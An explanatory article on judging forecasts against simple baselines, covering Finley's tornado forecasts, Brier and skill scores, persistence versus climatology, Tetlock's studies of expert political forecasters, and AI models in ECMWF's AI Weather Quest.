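# Simple baselines for judging AI forecasts and advice

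## How a forecast is measured against a simple rival

In forecasting, a baseline is a simple forecast or rule that needs no skill and that a more elaborate method must beat. "It will not rain tomorrow" and "next month's price will equal today's" are both baselines. Many such forecasts are right most of the time, so a high share of correct answers is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Meteorologists worked this out in the 1880s. Economists, political scientists and people who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems on questions about the future now also use the tools that meteorologists built for weather.

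### Finley's tornado forecasts

John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast tornadoes in the spring of 1884. Twice a day he studied the surface weather map and declared whether conditions in districts of the central and eastern United States were favorable for a tornado over the next 8 or 16 hours. Murphy (1996) pools the results for March, April and May into one table in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode.

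| | Tornado followed | No tornado followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680) out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after these results appeared, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a person who wrote "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times. That person would have been right 98.2% of the time without studying the weather.

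The two sets of forecasts differ only on the 100 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado. Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms on those occasions, so "never a tornado" was right 44 more times. A forecaster of rare events can therefore beat "never" on percentage correct only if more than half of the alarms come true. Finley managed this for the 8-hour periods in May, when 8 of 10 alarms came true and Finley's accuracy was 98.6%, against 97.5% for "never".

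Finley's forecasts still carried information. A tornado followed 28% of his "yes" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no" forecasts, making a tornado about 33 times as likely after a "yes". The base rate, or the share of all occasions on which a tornado occurred, was 1.8%. Wladimir Köppen, who wrote about the affair in 1893, proposed checking forecasts this way, by seeing whether different weather follows opposite forecasts. In Murphy's account, Köppen applied the check to temperature forecasts for Hamburg in the summer of 1883. Warm weather followed 17% of month-ahead "warm" forecasts and 14% of month-ahead "cold" ones, so those forecasts were worthless. For daily forecasts, warm weather followed 77% of the "warm" ones and none of the "cold" ones.

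Such information can be worth paying for even when it lowers the percentage correct. Suppose a district office spends 1 unit each time it prepares for a tornado and loses 20 units each time a tornado strikes when it is unprepared. If it follows the forecast "never a tornado", it loses 51 × 20 = 1,020 units over the 2,803 occasions. If it prepares whenever Finley forecasts a tornado, it spends 100 units on preparation and loses 23 × 20 = 460 to the tornadoes he missed, a total of 560. Nichols, whose 1890 paper Murphy summarizes, weighed gains and losses in a similar way for rain forecasts and argued that the more important an event is, the smaller the probability that justifies a warning.

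Gilbert subtracted the hits that luck alone would produce. If 100 alarms and 51 tornadoes were scattered at random over 2,803 occasions, about 1.8 would coincide. Finley had 26.2 hits beyond that number. Gilbert divided these by 121.2, which is the number of occasions on which a tornado was forecast or happened, minus the 1.8 lucky hits. The result is 0.22, where 0 means no better than luck and 1 means perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (55%) and subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which Finley raised an alarm (2.6%), which gives 0.52. A third measure, by the mathematician M. H. Doolittle, gives 0.14. The three scores differ, but all put the forecasts above chance. Finley's forecasts for June 1885 also beat chance, scoring 0.14 on Gilbert's measure.

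### The Brier score and the skill score

Finley's published forecasts were a plain yes or no. When a forecaster states probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they actually believe. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. Even someone who knows the true chance therefore expects to score p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance.

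A raw Brier score means little until a baseline stands beside it. The skill score is the share of the baseline's error that a forecast removes:

Skill score = 1 − (forecast's score ÷ baseline's score)

Suppose a forecaster gives chances of rain of 70%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 10% for five days, and it rains only on the first. Counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, the squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.09, 0.25, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.08. If it rained on 20% of days in earlier years, a simple baseline is to forecast 20% every day. That baseline would have scored 0.16, so the forecaster's error was half as large. The same forecasts would look better against a weaker baseline.

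| Baseline | Brier score of the baseline | Skill score of the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every day | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| "No rain" every day | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 50% every day | 0.25 | 0.68 |

A forecaster who does worse than the baseline gets a negative skill score. If "yes" counts as 100% and "no" as 0%, Finley's Brier score is 0.034 and that of "never a tornado" is 0.018, which gives Finley a skill score of −0.86. If a reader instead translates each "yes" into 28% and each "no" into 0.9%, Finley's Brier score falls to 0.0153. Stating the base rate of 1.8% every time scores 0.0179, so Finley's skill score rises to 0.14, the same as Doolittle's measure. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, uses this comparison between the forecasts as issued, the forecasts after recalibration and the base rate to separate poor discrimination from poor calibration.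 Finley's forecasts distinguished dangerous days from quiet ones, but they implied far too much certainty. The 28% and 0.9% come from the same spring's results, so 0.14 somewhat overstates the forecasts' skill.

The common skill score formula works well for comparing forecasters on the same questions, but badly for comparing a weather model with a political analyst. It treats an error of zero as attainable, and for most events it is not. In *Predictability and forecast skill of solar irradiance over the contiguous United States*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) return to an older version that divides the improvement over the baseline by the largest improvement possible. If the baseline's error is 0.16, the lowest attainable error is 0.12 and the forecaster's error is 0.14, the common formula gives 0.125 and the older one gives 0.5. The common formula prevails because nobody knows the lowest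 attainable error for an election or a war.

The size of an improvement also depends on the error measure. Many weather studies report root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which falls by only 29% when the average squared error halves. Related scales include the ranked probability skill score, for forecasts over several ordered categories, and the Brier Index, on which higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

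### The usual baselines

Eight baselines cover most of the comparisons that forecasters make.

- Saying 50% to every yes-or-no question scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens. It is the weakest baseline in common use.
- Always saying "no" is strong wherever the events in question are rare, as Gilbert showed.
- The base rate, which meteorologists call climatology, is the past frequency of events of the same kind. For a quantity such as temperature, the past average plays this part.
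- Persistence is the forecast that the next value will equal the last one observed.
- Seasonal persistence repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, so that last December's sales become the forecast for this December.
- A trend forecast extends the recent change: if a rate rose by 0.2 points last month, it will rise by 0.2 again.
- A crowd forecast combines the forecasts of many people, as a prediction-market price or an average of stated probabilities. Copying it takes no skill, though producing it did, and a forecaster can lose to it and still know a good deal.
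- A simple statistical model fits a few numbers to past data. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, combined persistence, the monthly trend and the long-run average, and deliberately left out any physics of the ocean.

Small choices in how a baseline is built can change whether a model beats it. *WeatherBench* (2020), a set of data and tests for weather models that learn from past records, compares three simple forecasts of the pressure pattern about five kilometers up. Three days ahead, persistence has an error of 936, the average over the whole record has an error of 1,075, and the average for the particular week of the year has an error of 816. A model with an error of 900 would beat the first two baselines but not the third.

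### When the last value beats the average

When people forecast a quantity, they most often have to choose between persistence and the long-run average as the baseline. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, notes general agreement that the more accurate of the two should be the reference, and shows that a single number determines which one that is.

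Let the series have a stable average and a variance σ², the average squared distance from that average. Let ρ be the correlation between the value now and the value on the date being forecast. A ρ of 1 means the two always move together, and a ρ of 0 means today's value doesn't help predict the later one.

Forecasting the average gives an expected squared error of σ², by the definition of variance. Persistence errs by the difference between two values, each with variance σ². The variance of a difference is the sum of the variances less twice the covariance, and the covariance here is ρσ², so the error is:

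σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Persistence has a smaller squared error than the average only when ρ, the correlation between today's value and the future one, exceeds 0.5. When ρ is 0, persistence has twice the squared error of the average, because it adds the noise in today's value to the noise in the future one. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) describes the same limit for weather, where persistence's root-mean-square error settles at √2 times that of the average when the forecast is far enough ahead.

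A blend of today's value and the average does better than either alone. If today's value has weight k and the average has weight 1 − k, the expected squared error is σ²(1 − 2kρ + k²). This is smallest when k equals ρ, which gives an error of σ²(1 − ρ²). Meteorologists call this blend damped persistence because it shrinks today's departure from the average.

| Correlation ρ | Error of the average | Error of persistence | Error of the best blend |
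|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 σ² | 2.00 σ² | 1.00 σ² |
| 0.3 | 1.00 σ² | 1.40 σ² | 0.91 σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.00 σ² | 1.00 σ² | 0.75 σ² |
| 0.8 | 1.00 σ² | 0.40 σ² | 0.36 σ² |
| 0.95 | 1.00 σ² | 0.10 σ² | 0.0975 σ² |

At ρ = 0.8, a new model with an error of 0.38 σ² has a skill score of 0.62 against the average and 0.05 against persistence. Both scores would support a claim of success, but its score against the blend is −0.06. The blend matters most at ρ = 0.5, where a model could score 0.25 against both simpler baselines yet do no better than a weighted average of the two.

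The correlation between the latest value and later ones usually fades with time, so the right baseline depends on the length of the forecast. Griffies and Bryan (1995), in *North Atlantic thermohaline circulation predictability in a coupled ocean-atmosphere model*, studied a simulated ocean current whose correlation decays over about five years. The error of a forecast that blends the latest value with the average reaches half the variance after 1.7 years, compared with 1.4 years for persistence, which repeats the latest value. By about 3.5 years the correlation has fallen to 0.5, and persistence is no better than forecasting the average.

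Murphy observed that these results were already about 30 years old in 1992 and had barely affected practice. He expected many published skill scores to fall if forecasters adopted the blend. Solar forecasters eventually took up the advice. Dazhi Yang, quoted in Meteorological Technology International's *Researcher develops standard for assessing accuracy of solar weather forecasts*, complained that in that field "all papers claim superiority, which is clearly not possible". *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts* (Yang, Alessandrini and colleagues, 2020) recommended the blend as the standard reference. Some AI weather research also uses it. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) compares forecasts of weekly weather four weeks ahead with the climate average plus damped persistence.

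The derivation assumes that the average and variance stay constant over time. Seasonal changes violate that assumption, so *Long-Range Distillation* subtracts the normal value for the time of year before applying the blend. A series that drifts without returning to a fixed level has no stable average to use in the blend.

A method can become too complex to serve as a baseline. In *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022) want a reference method that needs no special knowledge, and they prefer a very simple method to an elaborate one that is only slightly better. Among the methods that meet these criteria, they would use the most accurate. The blend easily qualifies because it needs only an average and a correlation from past data.

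### The trap in a pooled base rate

A base rate can also be too weak because it lumps unlike cases together. Suppose that half the questions in a test concern events that happen 10% of the time and half concern events that happen 90% of the time. The base rate over the whole test is 50%, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who knows only which group a question belongs to forecasts 10% or 90%, and expects to score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in both groups. That forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64 against the pooled rate, but zero against each group's own rate.

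*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) shows that pooling places with different climates can make forecasts with no skill appear skillful. Its example is an imaginary planet with two islands, one warm and one cold, where each day's forecasts are random draws from the local climate, unrelated to that day's weather. When the islands were pooled, forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero appeared more skillful the more the two climates differed.

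Pooling locations with different climates can raise a forecast's score substantially. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of more than 5 millimeters of rain in a day across the United States, for January and February from 1979 to 2003. They used the equitable threat score, a later name for Gilbert's 1884 measure. The score was about 0.415 with all locations in one table, but about 0.28 when they sorted locations into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group and averaged the results.

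Pooling also makes differences between forecasters look smaller. In the example with two groups of questions, a forecaster who only uses the group rates scores 0.09, while one with some insight into individual cases might score 0.07. The second forecaster's error is 22% lower, but measured against the pooled rate, the skill score only rises from 0.64 to 0.72.

Whether the pooled rate is unfair depends on how hard the cases are to sort. Anyone can tell a warm island from a cold one, but telling a likely coup from an unlikely one may be most of the difficulty in forecasting coups, and a forecaster who can do it deserves some credit. The fair baseline uses whatever grouping was available to everyone beforehand. Hamill and Juras advise scoring each group separately where there are enough cases, and checking that a forecast of the local base rate has zero skill.

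### What makes a comparison fair

The forecaster and the baseline must answer the same questions. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for meteorologists, includes this requirement in its definition of a skill score. It matters because how good a Brier score is depends on the questions. On events that happen 5% of the time, a score of 0.05 is slightly worse than the 0.0475 from always forecasting the base rate. On events that happen half the time, a score of 0.20 is a real improvement on the base rate's 0.25. When a forecaster skips questions, the baseline's score should leave out the same ones.

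The forecast and the baseline must also use information from the same date. Suppose that a series has a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next and 0.64 over two days. A blend of the latest value and the long-run average has a mean squared error of 0.36 σ² if it starts from today's value and 0.59 σ² if it starts from yesterday's. A model that applied this blend to today's value would show a skill score of 0.39 against the same blend with data one day older, solely because its data were newer.

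Once the questions and dates are matched, the comparison should use the paired difference, which is the baseline's error minus the forecaster's error on each question. Hard questions tend to be hard for everyone, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 200 questions, and one has a Brier score 0.02 lower than the other. Their squared errors each have a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions and a correlation of 0.9. If the scores are treated as unrelated samples, the gap has a standard error of 0.025, so it could easily be luck. The paired differences give a standard error of 0.008, which makes the gap two and a half times its standard error.

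A gap half that size would need about 500 questions to reach even two standard errors. That count assumes the questions are independent, and ten questions about one election provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than ten. A large total can also mislead when the two forecasts mostly agree. Finley issued 2,803 forecasts, but only his 100 tornado alarms affect the comparison with "never a tornado", because the two score the same on every other occasion.

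Finally, the baseline should use only what people could have known at the time. In 1889, H. H. Clayton objected that Gilbert's measure took the frequency of tornadoes from the same months as the forecasts instead of from earlier records. A base rate from the test itself fits the outcomes better than any rate a forecaster could have stated in advance. With 20 independent questions, its expected error is 5% lower than that of someone who knows the true rate, so even that person would appear to have slightly negative skill. The comparison can instead favor the forecaster if the researcher tries several baselines and reports the one that did worst. Choosing the baseline using earlier data, before the outcomes are known, prevents both problems.

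## Political experts against chance and simple extrapolation

Political forecasts are harder to check than Finley's tornado warnings, because pundits seldom give a date or a probability. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent nearly two decades collecting forecasts that had both, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The book is best known for comparing experts with a dart-throwing chimpanzee, which represents random guessing, but it also compared them with rules and statistical models that extrapolate from the past, which were harder to beat.

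### The forecasts and how Tetlock scored them

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that they included officials, professors and journalists, with views from Marxist to libertarian. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that the typical participant had a doctorate and 12 years of experience.

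Each expert forecast the futures of four countries, two inside the expert's specialty and two outside it. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives an average of seventeen outcomes per country, covering elections, economic policy, growth, defense spending and regime survival. Most questions offered three possible answers. For economic growth, for example, the answers might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three.

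This format explains why accounts of the study disagree about its size. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) gives the number of forecasts as 82,361, while the University of Pennsylvania gives it as 28,000. The first number is about three times the second, as expected if the review counts every probability and the university counts every question.

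Tetlock gave each forecaster two scores. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, so lower is better. The discrimination score measures how far a forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better. Suppose an expert gives half of the events a 70% chance and the other half a 10% chance, and 50% of the first group and 10% of the second happen. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the calibration score is (0.04 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.02. Overall, 30% of the events happen, and each group's frequency is 20 points away from that, so the discrimination score is 0.2² = 0.04.

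The two scores combine into the Brier score:

Brier score = variance of the outcomes + calibration score − discrimination score

In the example, this is 0.21 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.19. A person who always said 30% would score 0.21, because that forecast has no calibration error and no discrimination. A forecaster therefore beats the base rate only when the discrimination score exceeds the calibration score.

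### The mechanical rivals

Tetlock set the experts against four kinds of rival that needed no political judgment.

- Equal probabilities give each of the three futures a 33% chance. This is the "chimp".
- Base rates came from both shorter and longer stretches of history.
- Case-by-case extrapolation looks at the recent trend in one country and predicts that it will continue. A cautious version gives the trend a little more than an equal share of the probability, and an aggressive version bets heavily on it.
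- Formal statistical models, called generalized autoregressive distributed lag models, predict a quantity from its own past values and from the values of related quantities.

Aggressive extrapolation can score worse than the chimp, which assigns equal probabilities. Suppose the cautious rule gives a continuing trend 45% and the aggressive rule gives it 90%. If trends continue 60% of the time, the expected Brier score for that answer is 0.26 for the cautious rule, 0.31 for the chimp and 0.33 for the aggressive rule. In this example, the aggressive rule beats the chimp only when trends continue more than about 62% of the time.

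### How the experts did

On average, the experts barely beat a forecast that gave every outcome equal probability. They also beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but they were no better than well-informed people from other fields. Open Philanthropy reproduces the scores of both groups of professionals, and the last column below shows the difference between the two scores.

| Forecasts | Calibration score (lower is better) | Discrimination score (higher is better) | Gain over the base rate |
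|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 0.021 | −0.005 |
| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 0.023 | −0.001 |
| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.001 |

A calibration score of 0.023 means that stated probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points. Short-term forecasts were for one or two years ahead, and long-term ones mostly for three to five. In every row, miscalibration worsened the forecasters' scores about as much as discrimination improved them, so they roughly tied with someone who always stated the overall frequency. That frequency is calculated from the outcomes themselves, so the comparison puts the experts at a slight disadvantage.

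Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reads the main chart in Tetlock's book as placing case-by-case extrapolation ahead of every group of humans. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, is more favorable to the experts, saying that the average forecaster beat or tied some of the algorithms. Both agree that the formal models won easily. According to Tetlock's figures, quoted in *Book Review* (2019), the models explained 47% of the variance in outcomes on average, while the best humans struggled to predict more than 20%.

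The experts lost mainly because they expected too much change. LeCompte reports that they gave too little probability to the status quo, and that specialists made this mistake more than non-specialists. They were also overconfident. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's 2015 book with Dan Gardner, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not. Forecasting 0% for events that happen 15% of the time gives a Brier score of 0.15, while forecasting 15% gives 0.13.

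Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject the popular claim that the study showed experts are no better than chance. They say it found that specialists struggled to beat outsiders, and to beat base rates on changes of leader, policy and the economy. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, calls specialists "barely more predictive" than the chimp, which is close to the average result. Tschoegl and Armstrong write that forecasters frequently did worse than equal probabilities, which can be true of many individuals or questions even if the average is slightly better.

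Calibration alone can also make the experts seem worse than the chimp. If the three futures occur 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, always saying 33% gives a calibration score of 0.014, which is better than any in the table, even though it has no discrimination.

The difference between the two versions matters for how people use expert advice. Some British politicians and commentators cited the book as a reason to ignore experts on the consequences of Brexit. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading". If experts lose to a trend line, that is a reason to consult the trend line first, but it doesn't make an uninformed guess as good as an expert's. The undergraduates' results suggest that it is worse.

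### Did the questions favor the rivals?

Bryan Caplan, an economist writing at Econlib (2005), objected that Tetlock's questions were a skewed sample because they left out the easy ones, on which experts would have done far better than random guessing. He argued that the answer options also helped random guessing, because someone who understood the subject had already narrowed the future down to three sensible possibilities. This is a good objection to the comparison with chance, but a much weaker defense of the experts against extrapolation, since a rule that predicts no change would also do well on easy questions.

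Another complaint is that the statistical rivals had an advantage because many of the outcomes change slowly. This year's government spending, for example, is a good guide to next year's. For a stable series, a blend of the latest value and the long-run average can explain 47% of the variance, the average for the formal models, if the correlation between the latest value and the one being forecast is only 0.69. A model could therefore reach 47% without predicting any revolutions. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2006), Bayesian Investor asks how anyone would build a numerical series for the end of apartheid, and the 47% is little evidence of how well the models would predict events of that kind.

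The experts could see the same slow trends and were free to put most of their ten points on "about the same". They would have scored better if they had done so more often. Defenders can still argue that experts are useful for spotting the rare break in a trend, which an average over many uneventful years hides. Tetlock tested a version of this defense by giving extra credit for bold forecasts that came true. LeCompte reports that no reasonable bonus was enough for the "hedgehogs", Tetlock's name for experts who apply one big idea everywhere, to catch up with the "foxes", who draw on many ideas. The foxes themselves did much worse than the formal models.

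Slow-changing outcomes can also be too easy for a fair test of experts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues returned to forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over periods of up to 25 years. They wanted rare events, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over the 25 years. They point out that it was easy to see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to build a bomb. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The samples were small, and the researchers present the study as a starting point for further work.

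### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's first study gave experts little reason to try hard, because it promised them anonymity and had no public winners. A tournament that began in 2011 changed those conditions and the baseline. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, had five research teams forecast the same world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, and most of the questions it answered were about events one to six months away.

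The Good Judgment Project's control was a crowd forecast, the simple average of probabilities from volunteers randomly assigned to work alone and without training. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method beat this average by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Kokotajlo, drawing on *Superforecasting*, reports that the project beat the control by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and interprets such percentages as reductions in the Brier score. IARPA had asked teams to beat the control by 20% in the first year and 50% by the fourth.

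Much of that lead came from better ways of combining forecasts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit these with 35%, and recruitment, training and working in teams or markets with roughly 10% each. The main step was to push the average forecast away from 50%. If several people each say 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence supports more than 70%. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%. Anyone could have done the same to the control group's average, so a plain average was too easy a baseline for the project as a whole. An expert Kokotajlo interviewed thought later data made this step's success look like a fluke.

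The project also named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters each year and put them in elite teams. About 70% of them kept the title the following year, too many for their results to be mostly luck. The best individual in the second year had a Brier score of 0.14, on a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2. Random guessing would have scored 0.53 on the same questions, which gives that forecaster a skill score of 0.74 against guessing. The same forecaster's lead over the control group was a little more than 60%.

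Superforecasters also beat market prices. According to figures Kokotajlo quotes, the elite teams beat the project's own prediction markets, in which volunteers traded on the outcomes, by 15% to 30%. Tetlock told a seminar that the project had also beaten a market inside the intelligence community by 25% or 30%, although the analysts trading there had classified information. These are the project's most impressive comparisons, because market prices are much harder to beat than random guessing.

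They don't overturn the earlier result about extrapolation, because they compared people with other people over much shorter periods. Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart from the project in which ordinary forecasters were close to chance about 375 days before a question closed, while superforecasters were still well above it. In Edge (2015), Tetlock said that on questions five years ahead it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance, and that those who did were no better than simple extrapolation. The best AI systems now approach superforecasters, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, but superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that looked less far ahead.

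### Which base rate?

The Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers to begin with a base rate and then adjust it. When forecasters labeled the principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive link to accuracy. Kokotajlo wonders whether the link exists partly because questions with an obvious comparison class are easier. Many political questions have several comparison classes that lead to different answers, which philosophers and forecasters call the reference-class problem.

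Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster must estimate whether a president who has ruled for 22 years will leave office in the next 12 months. One reasonable reference class is every national leader in the region, of whom 80 left office over 400 leader-years, a base rate of 20%. Another is leaders who had already ruled for at least 20 years, of whom 3 left over 50 leader-years, a base rate of 6%. The second class seems closer to this president's case, but its rate is based on only three departures, and a fourth would raise it to 8%.

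A forecaster who says 10% can look skilled or ordinary depending on which reference class is used for the baseline. Suppose leaders leave 10% of the time across many questions like this one. The forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the 20% baseline and 0.0916 for the 6% baseline. The skill score is 0.10 against the 20% baseline and 0.02 against the 6% baseline.

Arguments over the right class can go on indefinitely. Kokotajlo quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, who calls them "reference class tennis". Besides fixing the class in advance, a researcher can report the result against more than one class, as Tetlock did with base rates from different periods, or average the classes' base rates. In the example, the average is 13%, its expected score is 0.0909, and the forecaster's skill score against it is only 0.01. Superforecasters often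 combine several classes this way.

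## AI weather forecasts against the climate average

Weather forecasters, like political forecasters, lose skill as they predict further ahead, but over weeks instead of years. Since August 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a live contest, the AI Weather Quest, for machine-learning forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) explain in *AIFS-SUBS* that this range is hard because information about the atmosphere's starting state fades within two to three weeks, while slower influences such as ocean temperatures are still weak. The main baseline is the climate average, or climatology, which most of the teams that completed the first two rounds did not beat.

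### The task and the score

A new round begins every Thursday, and entrants have until Sunday to submit. They forecast the average temperature, average sea-level air pressure and total rainfall for two later weeks, days 19–25 and days 26–32, on a global grid. Temperature and rainfall count only over land. Since the weather has not happened yet, the outcome cannot leak into the forecasts.

Entrants give probabilities for five ranges, which ECMWF's *Evaluation System* defines separately for each place and time of year. ECMWF takes 100 past weeks, from five dates around the target date in each of the previous 20 years, and sets the limits so that a fifth of those weeks fall in each range. Climatology therefore gives every range a 20% chance.

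The ranked probability skill score extends the Brier skill score to ranges that have an order. The scorer first adds up the probabilities from the lowest range upward, then compares the running totals with the outcome:

Ranked probability score = sum over ranges of (F − O)²

Here F is the forecast probability that the value falls in a given range or a lower one, and O is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster expects a warm week at one grid point and assigns probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% to the five ranges, from coldest to warmest. The week's temperature then falls in the fourth range.

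| Running total up to | Coldest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Warmest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Climatology | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.365 for the forecast and 0.60 for climatology, so the skill score is 1 − 0.365/0.60 = 0.39. If the week had fallen in the coldest range instead, the sums would have been 1.765 and 1.20, and the skill score −0.47. Running totals penalize a near miss less than a distant one.

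If the five ranges really had chances of 10% to 30%, as in the example, a forecaster who gave exactly those probabilities would have an expected skill score of only 0.08, close to what a leading team achieves three weeks ahead. For the contest's official scores, ECMWF adds up the area-weighted errors over all places and weeks, then divides by the baseline's total.

### Which teams beat climatology

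The contest runs in 13-week periods, and a team gets an overall score only if it forecasts every quantity every week with the same model. *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026) gives the entry figures for the first two periods, and *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

| Period | Teams entered | Models entered | Teams with an overall score | Teams above climatology at both lead times |
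|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2025 | 35 | 60 | 13 | 5 |
| December 2025–February 2026 | 37 | 66 | 18 | 7 |

The teams that dropped out or skipped weeks did not necessarily forecast worse than climatology, so it is fairer to exclude them, which leaves 13 and 18 teams. The share of successful teams then barely changed, from 38% to 39%. The counts also use the best of up to three models per team, which slightly favors the entrants.

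Talib and colleagues took the rise from five to seven, along with better scores among lower-ranked teams, as a sign that teams were improving their systems. ECMWF's advisory board asked for a check on this. According to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026), much of the growth in successful models came from new entrants, while the number of established models that beat climatology stayed fairly stable.

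ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026) lists seven successful teams for winter, including ECMWF's own. ECMWF thus competes in a contest it organizes, and it also supplies the data used to score the forecasts. It publishes the scoring code and the submitted forecasts, so outsiders can check the results.

An AI model that works well a few days ahead can do very badly a few weeks ahead. Fahamu, a team at a climate center in Kenya, ran an openly available ECMWF model from a family built to forecast up to about two weeks ahead. The model's weekly rainfall scores for days 19–25, shown in ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025), ranged from −1.0 to −1.45, which means its error was at least twice that of climatology. Schloer and colleagues found that a later version of the model develops strong biases when it runs beyond two weeks.

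ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU (the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University), SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers for March–May 2026. It does not list MicroEnsemble, the Microsoft-led team that won the first two periods. The fourth period ended in August. ECMWF invited CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and CLINT to present at its September webinar on the whole first year, according to its *Register for the AI Weather Quest*. ECMWF's *What's next?* (2026) reports that the contest had drawn more than 250 competitors, 55 teams and 100 models by July 2026.

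ECMWF scheduled two more targets for the competition, starting in November 2026. One is the number of tropical storm days in an ocean basin. The other is the phase of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pattern of storminess that moves around the tropics. Some phases are more common than others, so the baseline is how often each occurred at that time of year over the past 20 years.

### Does warming make the baseline too easy?

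The midpoint of the 20-year reference period was about ten years ago, and the world has warmed since then. WDRB (2026) reports that the ten warmest Junes since 1850 have all come since 2015. A person who knew nothing about the week in question should therefore beat "20% each" on temperature just by shifting the old odds toward warmth.

This advantage depends on how large the warming is compared with the usual variation at that place and time of year. The table assumes that weekly temperatures follow a bell curve and that the person knows the shift exactly.

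| Warming, in standard deviations of weekly temperature | Chance of the coldest range | Chance of the warmest range | Expected skill score of the adjusted climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 23% | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 13% | 29% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 37% | 0.13 |

Suppose a place has warmed by 0.3°C since the middle of the reference period. If its weekly temperatures have a standard deviation of 3°C, as they might in a continental winter, the adjusted climatology gains almost nothing. With a standard deviation of 1°C, which is more typical of the tropics, it scores 0.05. ECMWF's physics model scored 0.062 on temperature at three weeks and 0.036 at four weeks in the winter period, according to figures in ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026).

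So an adjusted climatology would very probably score above zero on temperature, and in some places it could match a good forecasting system. ECMWF's rules describe no correction for warming, and the contest's scores don't separate the warming trend from skill at forecasting particular weeks.

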